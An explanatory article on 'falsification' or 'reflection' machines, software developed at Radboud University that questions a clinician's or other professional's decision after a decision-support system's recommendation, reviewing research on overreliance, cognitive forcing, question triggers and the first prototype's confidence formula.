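# Falsification machines: software that questions a decision-maker before a decision is final

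## What a falsification machine is and where the idea came from

A falsification machine is software that questions a decision a person has just made, before the decision becomes final. It works beside a decision-support system, which is software that recommends an answer or predicts an outcome but leaves the final choice to a person. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, developed the idea from 2021 and have called it a "reflection machine" since 2022. They illustrate it with an imaginary visit to a general practitioner. A parent brings in a child with abdominal pain, which could be caused by appendicitis or a first tooth coming through, but also by stress, anxiety or violence at home. The doctor does the usual examination and types in the findings, and the decision-support system suggests winter flu. The answer is reasonable, and a busy doctor might well accept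 it without much thought. The falsification machine then displays a question asking whether the doctor has considered how the child's week at school went. The doctor may ask, hear about trouble at school and drop the flu diagnosis, or may hear nothing of interest and keep it. This example describes what a mature system might do, and the group's first prototype was much simpler.

The order of events defines the design. First, the decision-support system recommends an answer. The decision-maker, the person who must accept, reject or change the recommendation and is accountable for the result, then makes a choice. Only then does the falsification machine display a counter-question, which points the decision-maker to something that may count against the chosen answer. This is usually a feature, meaning one item of information about the case, such as a symptom. The decision-maker then keeps the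 answer or changes it. The machine does not propose an answer, and a counter-question can end up confirming the choice. For example, it might ask a doctor who has chosen flu whether the child has had a fever. If the parents report one, the doctor has more reason to say flu than before, but if there was none, the doctor has reason to consider other diagnoses.

In *Reflection Machines*, Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023) contrast decision-support systems, which loosely speaking think "for" the human, with their proposed machine, which thinks "against" them. Its counter-questions give the decision-maker a reason to look again, whereas a recommendation gives them a reason to stop looking. The group expects finished answers to make people less deeply involved in a decision and objections to make them more so, but acknowledges that objections take time and effort.

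The idea grew out of a worry about supervision. A person who takes the decisive steps from information to answer is "in" the loop, while a person who watches a machine take them, and approves or overrides its output, is "on" the loop. European law relies on people to supervise in this way. But people pay less attention when they are tired or bored, and Haselager and colleagues warn that the supervisor may end up "under" the loop, formally approving outputs without real reflection.

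Haselager and colleagues give an orthopaedic example in which a person, more or less by accident, does what a falsification machine is meant to do. A man of 40 has had low back pain for over a year. After he walks 500 metres the pain spreads to both legs, and it eases with rest. A prediction tool used in Nijmegen puts his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sends him to a combined physical and psychological programme, where the pain persists. A physiotherapist on the programme then thinks of spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirms it, and three months after surgery the symptoms are gone. Haselager and colleagues suggest that a reflection machine could have pointed the surgeon to that diagnosis at the outset. They may be right, but they chose the case knowing how it ended, so it doesn't show how many other patients would be sent for unnecessary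 scans if surgeons were asked the same question.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Overreliance means accepting a machine's recommendation when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) contrasts both with "appropriate reliance", the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The rate of overreliance in recent experiments ranges from under 2% to about 75%, partly because they count different things.

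The high figures come from studies that count every case in which the advice was wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on decisions about tutoring, tutors who saw only the AI's label went wrong in 66% of such cases, and people recruited online in 75.5%. Some of them would have gone wrong without the AI, so these figures overstate its influence, although a control group without AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed wrong advice in 56% of the relevant trials with one interface and in 65% with a richer one. The richer interface made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

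Clinicians are not immune. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment from 2026 with mostly nurses, found that they accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported less trust in those than in the correct ones. Doubt was present, then, and it often failed to reach the decision. (The same paper contrasts this with 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study, who relied little on AI overall.)

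*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters simulated the AI system, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, and results in ordinary practice may be quite different.

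The problem looks milder in studies that take into account what people believed before they received advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When wrong advice contradicted a person's correct judgment, the person kept that judgment in 80% of cases. When correct advice contradicted a wrong judgment, people adopted the advice in only 34%. By this measure, ignoring correct advice is a bigger problem than following wrong advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study that compared readings before and after AI feedback, found a similar pattern. Wrong feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points (9.6 among students), while correct feedback raised it by about 13.

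The lowest rate is in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where the AI misled question-answering teams in only 1.7% of the cases in which they had started out correct. But when a team had a wrong answer and one AI agreed with it, the team passed up correct help 64.5% of the time. Errors seem least likely to be corrected when person and machine agree, which is also when an ordinary decision-support system gives the person no further reason to think.

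How much people rely on AI advice also depends on the stakes. Across five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice almost stopped people from suspending judgment, though the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy had no consequences for them, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it and got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy made them rely on the AI less and override it more. This is a reason for some caution in applying laboratory rates to surgeons or judges, who have much more to lose than paid volunteers.

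Overreliance on recommendations is real and sometimes very large, but people don't always overrely, and underreliance can be more common. A falsification machine can be used against either, because it can question a decision to reject a recommendation as well as a decision to accept one.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

In most of this research the advice is usually right, so rates of overreliance don't show whether people are better off with a decision-support system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They made two comparisons that are easy to confuse.

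People working with AI did clearly better than people working alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64 (the difference between two averages in standard deviations). But they did worse than whichever did better on its own, the person or the AI, with a g of −0.23 overall and −0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, the kind relevant to a falsification machine. AI advice therefore helped the people who received it, but leaving the whole task to the stronger party would on average have given better results. The statement in the paper's discussion that the combinations did worse than "either the human alone or the AI alone" could be misread as meaning that the advice made people worse, which the g of 0.64 rules out.

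Two tasks from one experiment in the collection illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%, which was much better than people alone but slightly worse than the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In the pooled results too, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

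If they are right, the value of a counter-question should depend heavily on who receives it. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A counter-question prompts that person to reconsider the case, which may help a good judge of the advice catch an error but could just as easily lead a poor judge to abandon a correct answer.

Explaining the system's recommendations, the obvious remedy, made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, and neither did displaying the AI's confidence. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and identified a lack of feedback as a possible reason. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With explanations but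 no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3), but the interval around it included zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so this is a correlation that further work would need to test.

The Nijmegen group cites the weakness of explanations as a reason to use questions. *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems* (Fischer, 2024) describes one experiment in which explanations failed to help clinicians recognise wrong recommendations, and another in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Fischer supposes that a question engages people more and gives them something to act on, but he acknowledges that this is an assumption.

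### From debiasing to reflection

Kydd (1989), in *Cognitive biases in the use of computer-based decision support systems*, suggested several ways to free people from their biases when they decide with a computer's help, and tested one of them. Venhuizen (2022), in *The Functional Preference of Policemen when Using a Reflection Machine*, a bachelor's thesis from Nijmegen, names Kydd's "external debiasing technique" as a forerunner of the falsification machine. By Venhuizen's account, Kydd saw that users may begin to treat the computer's output as the truth and stop taking part in the decision without noticing, and proposed to keep them involved by trying to falsify their final decision. Kydd found that biases did hamper computer-supported decisions and, after a discouraging test, concluded that debiasing "may be very difficult to achieve".

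A more direct ancestor is the critiquing system, expert software that comments on a solution after the user has proposed it. In a 1998 report on critiquing systems for design, Robbins classified their components, or "critics", by the kind of fault they look for. The Nijmegen group borrowed three of these types, which can be illustrated with the case of the child with abdominal pain. A correctness critic compares the user's solution with a trusted reference, which in the medical version is the decision-support system's own diagnosis. If the system attributes the pain to the situation at school and the doctor attributes it to eating habits, the machine asks about the discrepancy. A consistency critic compares the doctor's diagnosis with the facts of the case, and would flag a diagnosis of flu in a child without a fever. An alternative critic proposes a different solution, here child abuse,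 and the machine might ask whether anyone has checked for bruises. Ranking these candidates and choosing one question is a separate technical problem.

The correctness critic finds no discrepancy when the doctor has simply accepted the recommendation, so a machine that relied on this type alone would raise no questions in exactly the cases where overreliance occurs. The other types can still produce objections, because they draw on the facts of the case or on a different diagnosis.

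The name "falsification machine" comes from a series of student theses at Radboud. The earliest, *Falsification Machines* (January 2021), presents the design as a variant of the critiquing system that is meant to increase the user's sense of responsibility rather than improve their performance. *Falsification Machines Merits, deficits and solutions to commonly associated problems* (July 2021) describes its function as keeping the decision-maker alert and engaged with the matter at hand. Van der Drift's *Falsification Machines and Meaningful Human Control* (2021) proposes a more radical design that replaces the recommendation altogether with falsifying questions. Van der Drift also tested the idea on people, as did some of the students who followed. Most later work keeps the recommendation and adds the questions to it.

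By January 2022 the name had changed to "reflection machine". Venhuizen's reason is that falsifying means trying to refute the user's decision, whereas reflection makes the user more aware of the motives behind it. Venhuizen calls this "a thin line" but thinks it matters, because a falsification machine could easily provoke resistance and a reflection machine may come across as supportive. The evidence was slight, consisting of an interview with one police officer in training and conversations with the officers who were about to take part in a small experiment on stopping and searching passers-by. Both suggested that the old name could make a negative first impression.

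It is debatable how much changed besides the name. A machine that only made people aware of their motives could simply ask why they chose as they did. But Haselager and colleagues, who use the new name, still have the machine think "against" the proposed decision and say it may offer counterarguments. This is still falsification, so the older term remains a fair description of the design.

When the group published its first prototype in 2022, it said the main goal was to make decision-making less passive and so increase meaningful human control, in which the outcome reflects a person's reasons and others can trace it back to that person. The machine is therefore meant to improve how someone decides, which is separate from whether the decision is right. The researchers accept that accuracy will matter a great deal to anyone considering such a system. They also want the questions to involve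 the user more without systematically pushing the user towards or away from the recommendation. A counter-question can turn a wrong decision into a right one, or the reverse. By the group's standard, a doctor who thinks hard about the child's week at school and then wrongly abandons the flu diagnosis has still decided better.

That separation is hard to keep up for long. By 2024 Fischer was describing a "question-asking machine" meant to calibrate reliance, so that physicians use the system's information without following it blindly. Reliance is well calibrated only if people accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and checking that requires looking at how the decisions turned out.

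## When the machine speaks, and how often

The Nijmegen group's first prototype used four short cases, two medical and two legal. In each, the user sees a recommendation, makes a provisional decision, gets a question about it and then makes a final decision. In one case, the user reads about a patient who is losing weight without trying to, sees which illness the decision-support system suggests, and provisionally picks colon cancer, depression, an overactive thyroid or type 2 diabetes. The researchers allowed only one question per decision to avoid overloading people.

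The provisional decision gives the machine something definite to question. Asking about the patient's mood is a reasonable way to challenge a provisional diagnosis of colon cancer, but fairly pointless if the diagnosis is depression. However, the question comes late, after the person has seen the recommendation and perhaps accepted it, and they may regard the case as closed.

The group's more recent prototype departs from this order. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, rebuilt a tool that clinicians already use to choose treatments for chronic low back pain, and put questions on the same screen as the predicted results of each treatment, so a clinician can read them before deciding. One of the five questions asks whether the prediction changes the clinician's initial judgement, which assumes the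 clinician had one before seeing the screen. Six spine specialists told the researchers that timing matters, and that questions could be useful reminders when a clinician is less focused, such as at the end of the day. But they generally doubted that these questions would help them reflect, because the questions covered things they check anyway or consider less important. Fischer and colleagues did not compare showing questions with the recommendation to showing them after the decision, so it remains open which works better.

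### Asking for the person's own answer first

Other designs ask for the person's own answer before showing any recommendation, to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they saw the recommendation only after deciding on their own.

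This order also leaves a record that a falsification machine could use. Suppose a doctor attributes a child's abdominal pain to stress, then switches to flu after seeing that the system recommends it. The machine can ask about the switch only if it has both answers. Otherwise it can't tell this doctor from one who thought of flu from the start, even though the doctor who switched is much more likely to have given in to the recommendation.

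This takes more effort, because the person has to work through every case without help, including the many in which the recommendation would have been right. *AI help me think but for myself* describes a related trade-off in an investment task. One AI tool, ExtendAI, built on participants' own reasons for a decision, while another simply made recommendations. ExtendAI fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommending tool took less mental effort and gave people more new insights.

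A designer could combine the two, so that the decision-maker gives their own answer, sees a recommendation, makes a provisional decision, gets a question, and then makes the final decision. This would be the slowest arrangement, and whether it is worth the time depends on how much the extra thinking helps.

### An early test of cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing designs make people think for themselves before they accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives as examples checklists, diagnostic time-outs and the requirement to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI recommendations and tested three forms of it with 199 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

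Participants saw photographs of meals and, in each meal, had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten, so a guesser would get both right about 1% of the time. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it recommended replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate.

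Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different condition in each block. The first question in each block was for practice. One condition had no AI. In two others, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining three conditions used cognitive forcing. In "on demand", participants had to click a button to see the suggestion. In "update", they answered on their own, then saw the suggestion and could revise their answer. In "wait", they watched a message for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

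| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole answer right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

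When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who removed the right ingredient. But nearly half of those under cognitive forcing still followed the wrong suggestion, and people without any AI did much better on the same questions. Over all questions, forcing made no significant difference.

The likely explanation for that last result is that forcing, which clearly helped when the AI was wrong, made people slightly worse when the AI was right. With three wrong suggestions in every twelve, the averages in the table imply that people chose the right ingredient in about 72% of the AI's correct cases when they saw the suggestion at once, and in about 67% under forcing. This is a rough calculation from adjusted averages, but it shows how a small loss on many questions can cancel out a large gain on a few.

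The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to think that committing to an answer first works better than waiting for half a minute. With roughly 45 people in each condition, though, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. All three were ways to make people think before they accepted advice. None questioned people after they had seen a recommendation and decided, so the results are only indirect evidence about a falsification machine.

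Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* repeats this now-standard warning and adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance or trust. The original evidence is weaker than the warning suggests. Participants found the system more complex under forcing (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not find the task harder, and the differences in trust and preference were not significant. Most of the support comes from correlations showing that people who trusted and liked the AI less did better when it was wrong. But they may have trusted it less because they noticed its mistakes.

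In two later experiments, reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar in short texts. Every participant received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanation was meant to force people to think, since they had to work out the rest themselves. It reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but the full explanation reduced it more.

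As in the 2021 result, making people think helped, but this time full explanations, which had served Buçinca's participants so badly, came out best. The difference may be due to the tasks. A person can check an explanation of a shortest path by adding up the numbers along it, but an explanation of why one ingredient should replace another is of little use if the AI has overlooked the ingredient that matters. This suggests that a falsification machine's questions will help most when they lead the person to something they can check.

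### Who benefits

People differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questionnaire items and split their participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing made both groups better at choosing the ingredient to remove, raising accuracy from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. Accuracy on the whole answer rose from 2% to 11% in the high group but only from 3% to 6% in the low group, a change that was not significant.

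Buçinca and colleagues conclude from this that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think, and could widen the gap between them and others. The results support a weaker conclusion. The two groups gained about equally on the first half of the task. The researchers also analysed each group separately, and finding a significant gain in one but not the other does not establish that the gains differed. The groups differed more clearly in their opinions of the interface. Under forcing, people high in need for cognition, who gained the most, trusted the AI less and liked the system less, while the others' ratings hardly changed.

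De Jong, Paananen and colleagues likewise found that people high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations. But in an experiment on loan decisions, people high and low in this trait did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental load.

Difficulty also seems to matter. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, summarises the 2025 experiments as showing that people engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason through the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. People depend most on a recommendation in hard cases, but a falsification machine's questions may help least there, because people have no reasoning of their own to compare with the advice.

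De Jong expects novices to benefit from support that leaves room for independent reasoning, but expects experts who can already judge the advice to find the same support tedious. The spine specialists whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed similarly said the questions could help newcomers understand how the system works and keep them from simply relying on its prediction. One example was previous surgery, which can weigh heavily in the prediction even if the operation was 20 years ago and hardly matters any more. A novice might need a question to notice this, whereas an expert already knows it.

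### What can trigger a question

The simplest rule is to ask after every decision, as the group's first prototype does. Nobody then has to judge which decisions are doubtful. The rule also avoids hinting at whether an answer is right. If a machine asks only when it calculates that an answer is probably wrong, people will soon learn that a question means "probably wrong" and silence means "probably right". The question then works as a second recommendation, whatever its wording. Asking every time therefore fits the group's wish not to push people towards or away from the recommendation.

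The disadvantage is the number of questions, so the group has also considered a trigger based on signs of thoughtlessness, such as accepting a recommendation very quickly. This is the most direct answer to overreliance, because it would respond to how someone decided rather than to what they decided. But speed is a poor measure of thought. An experienced doctor may correctly recognise an ordinary flu in seconds, while a distracted one may leave the screen open for five minutes and then click. Buçinca and colleagues, who are interested in slowing people down, also point out that quick pattern recognition is important to expertise. Users could also easily get around a minimum time by waiting. Comparing each decision with the same person's usual pace on similar cases would probably work better, though this too is untested.

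A third possibility is for the machine to ask a question when it has low confidence in the user's answer. The first prototype uses this confidence score to choose what kind of question to display. The researchers set the threshold at 25%, the chance that a blind guess among four possible answers is right. The prototype asks about a specific fact when the score is below 25% and defaults to "Are you sure?" when it is above.

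How often the score falls below such a limit depends heavily on how the machine calculates it. About nine in ten scores were under 25% when the prototype compared the user's answer with the facts of the case, but only about one in five were when it compared the answer with the system's recommendation. The same answers would therefore trigger a specific question nearly every time or only occasionally, depending on a technical choice that users never see.

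The machine can also speak when the user's answer differs from a model's. If the model is the decision-support system, the machine is a correctness critic and has nothing to ask once the user accepts the system's recommendation. The trigger is more interesting if the model represents the user.

### The Cognitive Shadow

The Cognitive Shadow is a prototype assistant that learns how a particular person makes decisions and notifies them when they depart from their own pattern. *Cognitive shadow* (Lafond, Tremblay and Banbury, 2013) describes the underlying method, "policy capturing". The person decides a series of cases, and a statistical model or machine-learning algorithm infers from the answers how much weight they give each feature of a case. The model then predicts their choice in a new case. If they choose differently, they may have made a slip. *Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using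 the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System* (Lafond, Labonté and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this reactive use, called "shadowing", from a proactive one in which the tool recommends a choice.

In *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025) applied the tool to a pilot's problem in an experiment with 44 students and employees of Université Laval in Canada. An aircraft is heading for bad weather, and the participant can stay on course, turn aside on either of two routes, or climb over the weather. Participants could weigh fuel against distance from the storm however they liked, as long as they had enough fuel and stayed out of the most dangerous zone. They completed 150 learning cases and then 20 test cases. In the test cases, the tool showed its own prediction as a recommendation only if the participant had chosen something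 else.

The researchers tested whether the tool would learn better if participants altered some cases themselves, changing one feature until their second choice became their first. On average it did not. The results also show how often a disagreement trigger fires and how people respond. In the group whose models learned from ordinary cases, the first choice matched the model in 71.8% of test cases, so the tool intervened in about 28%, or five to six times in 20 cases. After the intervention, agreement rose to 85.9%, so people switched to the model's choice in about half of those cases.

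In the other group, whose models had learned partly from the altered cases, people's first choice matched the model's prediction in only 58.9% of cases. The tool therefore intervened in about 41% of cases, and people switched after only about a third of the interventions. The comparison between the groups is imperfect, because when the researchers built both kinds of model for every participant, the difference in matching shrank and was no longer significant. Still, when a model predicts people poorly, the tool seems to interrupt them more often and change their minds less often.

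None of this shows that people decided better. So much depended on personal priorities that there was usually no correct answer, and the tool could only flag a choice as unusual for that person. The Cognitive Shadow also differs from a falsification machine in that it suggests a particular alternative instead of asking a question. But a falsification machine could use the same trigger, a departure from the person's usual decisions. Suppose a surgeon who normally tries physiotherapy first accepts a decision-support system's recommendation for immediate surgery. Comparing her decision with her earlier ones would give the machine a reason to question it, which a comparison with the system's recommendation would miss.

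For this to work, the model would have to learn from decisions the surgeon made without recommendations. If it learned from decisions she made with them, it would treat accepting recommendations as her normal behaviour. Either way, it would never question a mistake she makes consistently, because that mistake is part of her pattern.

### How rare a useful question becomes

Suppose doctors using a decision-support system make 1,000 decisions and get 950 right. If a machine questions every decision, only 50 of its 1,000 questions concern a mistake. If the doctors get 990 right, only 10 do. As people and their systems improve, a larger share of the questions interrupt someone who has made no mistake.

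A selective trigger improves the odds, but less than one might hope. Suppose a hypothetical trigger catches 80% of wrong decisions and raises a false alarm on 20% of right ones. That would be respectable for a system that has to judge a decision before anyone knows the outcome.

| Right decisions before any question | Asking every time: questions that concern a mistake | Selective trigger: questions asked | Selective trigger: questions that concern a mistake |
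|---|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 320 | 160 (50%) |
| 900 of 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 260 | 80 (31%) |
| 950 of 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 230 | 40 (17%) |
| 990 of 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 206 | 8 (4%) |

With 950 right decisions, five out of six questions from the selective trigger are still false alarms, and ten mistakes go unquestioned. With 990 right decisions, the machine interrupts people about 25 times for each mistake it questions. The false alarms come from the large number of right decisions, so a better trigger can reduce them but not eliminate them.

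People won't correct every mistake they are asked about. If they corrected half, asking every time would fix 25 of the 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. It would also question 950 right answers, and the gain would vanish if people abandoned just 2.6% of those. With the selective trigger, the figure is about 10.5%, because far fewer right answers are questioned. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually change their answers.

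By the Nijmegen group's standard, a question is useful if it makes the doctor think again, even if the doctor then confirms a correct diagnosis. But doctors are less likely to think again after a long run of questions that changed nothing.

### Habituation and time

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs. The first prototype's designers warned that similar questions, repeated often, could lose their effect. De Jong argues that this applies to reflective prompts in general, because users learn to respond to them without thinking, much as people dismiss familiar computer warnings. He cites a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues on how warnings that change their appearance reduce habituation. If this carries over to questions, a machine should vary how it asks. The first prototype's specific questions all open with "Did you consider the following?"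 and differ only in the fact that follows.

People will probably pay less attention to a falsification machine's questions as they get used to them, but the experiments on related designs were too short to measure this. Buçinca's participants worked for about 15 minutes. Those who used the Cognitive Shadow spent two hours in the laboratory and saw interventions only in the last 20 cases. A doctor who makes 20 supported decisions on each of 200 working days would face 4,000 questions a year if the machine asked every time. If she were right 95% of the time, 3,800 of those questions would be about correct decisions. She would probably give the last questions less attention than the first, so the finding that people changed their choice after half of the Cognitive Shadow's interventions is not a reliable estimate of the rate in daily use.

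De Jong also worries that even people who keep responding to the questions may come to reflect only when the machine prompts them. Someone who relied on it for years and then lost it would have neither the prompts nor the habit of checking their own judgement. He presents this as an open question, and answering it would take a study lasting months in which some participants eventually lose the machine.

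The time each question takes is easier to estimate. At 15 seconds each, 1,000 questions take a little over four hours. If 950 of the 1,000 decisions are right, the selective trigger in the example above would prompt 230 questions, taking just under an hour, and would reach 40 of the 50 mistakes. Four hours per 1,000 decisions may be easy to justify in spinal surgery but far too long for sorting routine insurance claims. De Jong points out that organisations often buy AI to make decisions faster, and that a product which slows people down has to compete with products that offer the same advice without the delay.

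Buçinca and colleagues propose to save effort by using the strongest forms of forcing only in the small share of cases where a model predicts that they will improve the decision. They suggest that the model take into account how uncertain the AI is and how much the person enjoys thinking. A falsification machine could likewise ask questions rarely in routine cases and more often when the recommendation is uncertain. Adapting to the person is more delicate, because the system has to assess who is competent in order to question novices more than experts. De Jong thinks professionals may lose some control over their own development as a result. He leaves open whether the system, the employer or the professionals themselves should decide who receives the questions.

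## How the machine chooses what to question

A doctor may record dozens of facts about a patient, but a machine that displays one question per decision has to pick one fact to ask about. A well-chosen question may point to the fact the doctor missed, while asking about something that could not change the diagnosis only wastes the doctor's time. The Nijmegen group's first prototype chooses the fact using a table of numbers and a measure of similarity, and most of the method is simple enough to work through by hand.

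### Inputs and modules of the first prototype

The prototype takes four inputs: a description of the case, the decision-support system's recommendation, the user's answer, and a table that links possible answers to features. Each row stands for an answer, such as flu, and each column for a feature, such as fever. A positive number means the feature goes with the answer, a negative number means it does not, and zero means the designers had no information about the link.

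The designers wanted the numbers to show how often a feature occurs with an answer. If 90 out of 100 people with flu had a fever, the entry for flu and fever would be 0.9. But they had no such counts, so they had a computer draw the values at random between 0 and 1, after deciding by hand which features belonged to which answers, using the case descriptions and Dutch medical websites. The facts of the case also become numbers, and a symptom that the patient definitely doesn't have gets a value between −1 and 0.

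Five modules then propose questions. Two of them are controls, which the designers included as a standard for judging the other three.

| Module | How it finds a question | Can it object when the user has accepted the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed control | Always proposes "Are you sure?" | Only in general terms |
| Informed control | Picks a feature of the case without regard to the user's answer | Only by luck |
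| Correctness | Compares the user's answer with the recommendation | No |
| Consistency | Compares the user's answer with the facts of the case | Yes |
| Differential | Should compare the user's answer with a diagnosis of its own | Yes in the design, no in the prototype |

Each proposed question comes with a feature and a weight. The weight is based on the machine's confidence in the user's answer, so a low weight marks a strong objection. A last step reduces the proposals to one question, either by averaging the weights that different modules give to the same feature or by taking the proposal with the lowest weight. The designers did not know which method would work better, and the choice can change what the machine asks. Suppose the consistency module gives fever a weight of 10% and the correctness module gives it 60%. If the machine uses the lowest weight, it asks about fever. If it averages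 the two, it gets 35%, which is above the designers' limit of 25%, so it asks "Are you sure?" instead.

According to *Falsification machines in medical decision making* (van Eerdt, 2021), the student thesis *Falsification Machines* described eight modules but implemented only three. The other five would have checked for dangerous combinations of prescriptions, suggested further tests, brought up earlier cases, listed the risks and success rate of the user's choice, and recommended alternative diagnoses. Recommending diagnoses would have made the machine a second decision-support system. The module for further tests might have been the most useful of the five, because the three existing modules can only use what is already in the record or the table.

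### How the confidence score works

To calculate its confidence in the user's answer, a module goes through the features that have a value for that answer in the table. It compares each value with the corresponding one in the case description or, for the correctness module, in the recommended answer's row. It then adds up the differences, divides by twice the number of features, and subtracts the result from 1:

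confidence = 1 − (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / 2n

Here a is the user's answer, b is what the module compares it with, and n is the number of features with a nonzero value for a. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. Two values can be at most 2 apart (1 and −1), so dividing by 2n keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Take a doctor who has chosen flu for a patient with a cough and aches but no fever. The numbers are invented.

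| Feature | Value for flu | Value for this patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| Cough | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Aches | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The differences add up to 2.1. Dividing by 6 gives 0.35, so the confidence in flu is 65%. Fever is by far the largest mismatch, so it would be the sensible thing to ask about. But the prototype drops any specific question with a weight above 25%, and based on this score alone it would ask only "Are you sure?"

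The score falls below 25% only if the average difference exceeds 1.5 out of a possible 2, so the case description would have to say that the patient lacks nearly every symptom of flu. Symptoms it doesn't mention have a value of zero, and if it mentioned none of the three, the confidence in flu would still be 60%.

To get the weight, the machine also multiplies the confidence by a number that depends on the feature, so that features with a larger difference are more likely to end up in the question. Without this multiplier, fever, cough and aches would all have a weight of 65%. Unfortunately, the designers describe the multiplier only in words, and different formulas that fit their description can lead to different questions. If the multiplier were 1 minus half the difference, fever would get a weight of about 10%, aches 55% and cough 62%, and the machine would ask about fever. If it were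 1 minus a quarter of the difference, fever would get 37%, and the machine would ask "Are you sure?" instead.

The multiplier probably had a large effect in the prototype as well. The random values in the table all lie between 0 and 1, so two answers can differ by at most 1 on any feature, and the formula cannot give the correctness module a confidence below 50%. Yet about a fifth of that module's weights in the technical test were below 25%. Something other than the formula must have lowered them, most likely the multiplier.

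The limit, which the designers took from the odds of a blind guess, is also hard to justify. The score measures how similar two lists of numbers are, not the chance that an answer is right. Four competing answers could easily all score 65%, even though their chances of being right would have to add up to 100%. A machine would avoid this problem if it compared the answers with one another and asked a specific question whenever another answer fitted the case better.

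Another weakness is that the formula counts only the features that have a value for the user's answer. If a child has bruises and the table has no value for bruises in the row for flu, the bruises don't change the confidence in flu. A good doctor might well treat a finding that the diagnosis doesn't explain as the best reason to think again.

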